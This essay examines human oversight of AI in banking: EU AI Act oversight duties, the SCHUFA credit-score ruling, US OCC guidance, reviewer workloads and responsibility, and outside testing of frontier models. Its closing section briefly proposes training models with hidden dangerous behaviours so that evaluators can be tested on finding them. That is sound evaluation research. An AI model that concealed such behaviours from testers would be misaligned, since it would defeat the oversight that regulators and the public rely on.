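The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

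These duties come close to the control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility. Under the Act, the hypothetical bank would be at fault for never sending its loan officer the validator's report. The Act places the duties on providers and deployers, so an overseer who misses an error does not break it, although her employer could discipline her. The main weakness is the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", which qualifies everything that overseers should be able to do. A provider could use it to justify enabling them to do very little.

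Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate verification matters because people in experiments checked less when they shared a task with a partner. But the article does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer.

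None of these duties applies yet, so nobody can measure how the oversight duties affect anyone's behaviour. The duties would have applied from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists individually, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Companies that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

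### A duty to make people aware of a bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their main criticism is that it requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, when the duty should fall on the deployer instead, or at least on both. The bias arises at the deployer, where the overseers work, and depends on both the system's design and the workplace. A software company can put a warning on a loan officer's screen, but it cannot give her fewer files to read or stop her manager from reversing her overrides. Article 26 covers some of this through training and support but doesn't mention the bias.

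Awareness may not help much anyway, since training about these errors only partly helped the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

The duty will also be hard to enforce. Suppose a loan officer accepted 1,000 recommendations last year and 30 of the borrowers defaulted. To prove that she was biased, a regulator would have to show that a careful officer would have refused some of those 30. The regulator could not infer this from the defaults alone, because good loans sometimes fail. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this problem in many oversight decisions, since often nobody can say what the correct decision was. They suggest the technical standards refer to the latest research on automation bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of requiring awareness of it.

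One way to do that would be to test overseers directly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the loan officer took a course. An experiment could mix 50 files with planted errors into her normal work and count how many she caught. If she caught 30, her true detection rate would probably be between 46 and 72 per cent. That estimate is imprecise but much more informative than a record that she took the course. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's own, and she would have to be unable to tell which errors were planted.

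### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then the person can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The law already applies when employees sign whatever a model recommends, so a lender can't avoid it just by having an employee sign each refusal.

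The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

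The court wanted to close a gap in legal accountability. The lender that refused the loan could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, argued that it had made no decision. If the court had accepted that argument, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either of them. The ruling placed duties on SCHUFA without releasing the lender from its own.

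A loan officer's signature therefore does not make a decision human if the officer always defers to an outside score. The ruling does not directly cover models that a bank builds and uses itself, but European data protection authorities take a similar view of such models. Under their guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

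She may still be morally responsible, because the court was protecting applicants and did not consider what the person who signs deserves. If she saw an eviction notice on the restaurant's door and signed anyway, she would be to blame whether or not the score legally counted as the decision. The ruling is more relevant to how outsiders should interpret her signature, because a signature alone is poor evidence that she controlled the outcome.

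When the model is more accurate than the loan officer, her best policy can be to always defer to it. If so, the bank should admit that its lending is automated and pay someone to reconsider refusals properly when applicants object, which would help them more than her signature does.

The court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score to avoid drawing strongly on it. The rate of agreement is not a good test by itself, because an officer who agrees with a score 98 per cent of the time may have looked at every file carefully or at none. A bank could find out more by asking her to record her own decision before she sees the score. If her decision differs from the score on 20 loans in 100 and she changes all 20 to match it, her judgement has no effect on who gets a loan.

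### What US examiners may ask

The US guidance of April 2026 excluded generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of these systems. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers ordinary customer-service programs as well as more advanced systems.

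According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the sixteen-component framework says a bank's board and senior managers "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, and may keep an inventory of systems. The OCC also distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before the bank acts on it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". Including practical ability is useful, because the loan officer had the authority to intervene but could not do so in practice.

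The OCC bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. But as Morrison Foerster points out, the framework sets no enforceable standard, so a bank that names no accountable executive has not violated the framework.

The OCC disclosed in a footnote that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that the content had been "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". It did not name the human, which matters little for a document the agency itself answers for. In a bank, the same sentence would be close to worthless, because a reader could not tell who had approved the text, what they had checked or whether they could have rejected it.

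The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The OCC's framework does leave banks' existing legal obligations unchanged, and US law already requires lenders to give applicants reasons for a refusal. But an accountable executive under the framework, like the model owner of 2011, would answer to the bank and its supervisor, not to the applicant.

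State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, though not most of the largest. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group published a playbook in September 2026 with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI. A request for documents could produce the defensive paperwork that Power described. Questions could work better if examiners ask about events, such as the last time a reviewer rejected an AI system's proposal and what the bank did next. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use some of their existing tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

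The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have also been asking banks in private whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have suggested that keeping overall accountability is more important than having a human in the loop (Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Their view fits the British approach of making one senior manager answer for a bank's models. It also reflects the practical difficulty that AI systems can produce proposals much faster than people can check them.

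### Three hundred proposals a day

Suppose the hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to manage its existing small-business loans. The agent can propose to extend a repayment date, raise a credit limit or demand early repayment, but no proposal takes effect until a reviewer presses "approve". If she receives 300 proposals in an eight-hour day and takes no breaks, she has an average of 96 seconds for each one.

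Suppose a bank reviewer receives 300 proposals a day, and 3 per cent of them, or nine, are wrong. Opening a customer's accounts and checking one proposal properly takes ten minutes, so she has time for 48 proper checks. If she chose those at random and approved the rest unchecked, she would on average examine only one or two of the nine errors. Checking all 300 properly would take 50 hours, so the bank would need more than six reviewers.

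She can catch more errors by sorting the proposals first. If she spends 20 seconds on each, she has 380 minutes left for 38 proper checks. If half the errors look odd enough at a glance to be among those 38, she will catch four or five. But this works only for errors with visible signs, and she would have to concentrate all day on proposals that are nearly always right. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have begun to worry that reviewers in this position stop noticing mistakes.

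Suppose the AI agent wrongly demands early repayment from a florist, the reviewer approves the demand, and the florist's business closes. The reviewer and the manager who set her workload meet the conditions of responsibility to very different degrees.

| Condition | Reviewer | Manager who set the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | Yes, since her approval put the demand into effect | Yes, through the choice of volume and staffing |
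| Control | Could reject any proposal, but seldom knew which to reject | Could hire reviewers or limit what the agent may propose |
| Knowledge | Knew that some proposals were wrong, but not this one | Knew, or should have known, that a proper check takes ten minutes |
| Freedom | Could object, perhaps at some risk to her job | Could change the workload, within a budget |
| Duty | To check every proposal, at least on paper | To make proper checking possible |

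Her causal role is unchanged, but she had control and knowledge only over errors she could have spotted in 96 seconds. If the screen showed that the florist had never missed a payment, and this should have stopped the demand, she is to blame for not reading it, but she has a good excuse if the mistake came from a misread lease on page 40 of the file.

After a week, however, she knows that she cannot do the job as the bank describes it, and she is responsible for telling someone. If she does, the manager can no longer claim not to know. If she says nothing for a year, she is partly at fault, although less so if people who complain tend to lose their jobs.

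The reviewer may well stop feeling that the decisions are hers, like the drone overseers whose AI left them only one option. Outsiders could still blame her, since the bank's log will show her name beside 300 approvals a day. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which overseers have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The log also records the time of each approval, so an investigator could work out from the times that she had a minute and a half for each one.

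### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect. Second, as a result, the policies legitimise the use of faulty or controversial algorithms by creating a false sense of security, and they let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm these algorithms cause.

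Officials who doubt the accuracy of a program that predicts which defendants will reoffend may adopt it anyway because a judge will always have the last word. If judges then mostly follow the program and it makes a bad mistake, the vendor and the officials can say that the judge decided. On this account, the oversight requirement diffuses responsibility before the failure by weakening scrutiny of the program, and afterwards it makes the judge a crumple zone who takes the blame.

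Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. Under this proposal, the hypothetical bank would have to run a trial before putting the agent into use. If reviewers with 96 seconds caught only one error in six, the bank could not present them as a safeguard.

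The experiments on automated aids support Green's view that oversight often fails. His claim about legitimacy is harder to establish, because we cannot learn from a survey of policies whether officials would have rejected the algorithms if no human had been assigned to watch them. His remedy is also a form of mandated review. An agency whose algorithm later failed could say that the public had approved it, much as JPMorgan's Ina Drew pointed to the experts who had reviewed her model. Still, people who review a whole system once, before anybody depends on it, have more time and power to refuse than someone with a queue of 300 proposals. Banks have no obvious equivalent of public approval, and they would resist publishing how their models work.

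### Why keep the reviewer

Even a reviewer who misses most errors may be worth having. If she catches two of the nine errors each day, she prevents about 500 in a working year. Whether she does more good than harm also depends on how many correct proposals she rejects and whether her presence makes other people careless.

A human overseer can also do things that error counts don't measure. Gaube and colleagues include spotting malicious manipulation and judging whether an outcome is fair among the things overseers do. They distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Someone who is bad at catching individual errors might still be able to take over temporarily when the system fails. A borrower who wants to contest a decision needs a person who can listen and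 has the power to reverse it.

The bank may be using her time badly. If one misunderstood rule causes six of the nine daily errors, she could spend a week finding it and then prevent six errors every day without approving anything. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and recommend it alongside checking individual outputs. It would also improve her moral position, since she would have the time and information to do what the bank expects of her. Green's argument is compatible with this, because he objects to relying on human oversight without evidence that it works.

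### What carries over from bank models

Much of bank model review works for AI too. A bank can still name an owner for an AI system, have someone other than the developer test it, tell users about its limits and give somebody the power to switch it off. Under the AI Act, a bank that follows the existing internal governance rules in financial-services law is considered to have met its duty to monitor a high-risk system. The differences are in what an approval can cover.

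Unlike the credit model's fixed formula, a generative system can answer the same question differently each time, so the validator has to test it repeatedly and estimate how often it goes wrong. If he runs 300 tests and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence, or three errors a day for the reviewer with 300 daily proposals. The result holds only for the version he tested, on cases like those he tried.

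Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's framework lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to systems that change quickly or that vendors update continuously. Adapting the frequency makes sense, but making the validator less independent seems much harder to justify, since a system that changes every week gives its developer more changes to get wrong.

A bank that rents a general-purpose model from a vendor usually cannot inspect the data behind it, and the vendor may replace the model without warning. If that happens after the approval committee votes, its members have an excuse like that of the man whose candle exploded in Matthias's example, because the product no longer behaves as described. The excuse is much weaker if they approved a contract that allowed unannounced changes, because they could have asked for notice of each update, or for the right to keep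 using the old version until the validator had tested the new one.

High volume makes the original approval more important. A loan officer who handled ten applications a day had some chance of noticing what the validator had missed. A reviewer with 96 seconds has much less chance, so the committee should not approve an agent on the assumption that the reviewer will catch its mistakes.

Autonomous action is the biggest departure from signing off on each action. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she has to approve every message, she might as well write them herself. If she reads only a monthly summary, she will find out too late if the secretary has told a journalist about unpublished work. They propose that she set rules, values and limits before the secretary starts, including when it must stop and ask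 her. Afterwards she would inspect its records and revise the rules. They think this arguably satisfies Article 14.

At the bank, the rules might allow the agent to extend a repayment date by up to 60 days but not to demand early repayment without human approval. They might also require it to stop if interest rates had risen by more than a percentage point in three months. The people who approve these rules would have roughly the committee's role and most of its responsibility. Baum and colleagues argue that the kind of failure shows whom to question. If the rules never mentioned interest rates, it would be whoever wrote them. If the rules were sound but staff configured the agent wrongly, it would be the staff, and if nobody read the records for six months, it would be whoever had that job. This could make responsibility much clearer. But a long list of rules may also give people an illusion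 of control over a system that can do things nobody thought to forbid, a danger that Baum and colleagues also discuss.

### Outside testing of frontier models

Proposals for the most capable ("frontier") AI systems are structured much like bank model review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

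The company's risk assessment corresponds to the developer's documentation, and the outside tester to the validator. The government would resemble a signatory who can refuse but need not formally approve. The validator at the hypothetical bank lacked the power to refuse. The waiting period would give testers time to finish before the company took the next step. It would also cover the use of a model inside the company that built it, which testing only before public release would miss.

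The bank cases suggest that it matters who chooses and pays the testers, since rating agencies took their fees from the sellers of the securities they graded. JPMorgan's office never automated its spreadsheets, and nobody made it do so. If a tester approves an AI model on conditions, a named person should therefore have to meet them. A company whose model caused harm could also say that the government had seen the test results and had not objected. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors likewise recorded no concern when the bank told them it might change its deposit assumption. Lawmakers could weaken this excuse by stating in the law that a lack of objection is not approval, and that the company's executives remain responsible for the decision to go ahead.

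Outside testing would not by itself make those executives less responsible, and a written warning would make them more responsible. A clean report would help excuse them only if the tests were good enough to justify their confidence. Even then, they would have chosen to run the risk, and much of it would fall on people who had no say in the decision and no contract with the company.

Green's objection also applies here, because a mandatory test that misses dangerous behaviour could reassure everyone while development continues. He would ask for evidence that the tests work. A regulator could have a separate team train a model to have hidden dangerous behaviours, then check whether the testers found them. If the testers missed most of them, an executive who knew this could not reasonably treat a clean report as proof that a model was safe.
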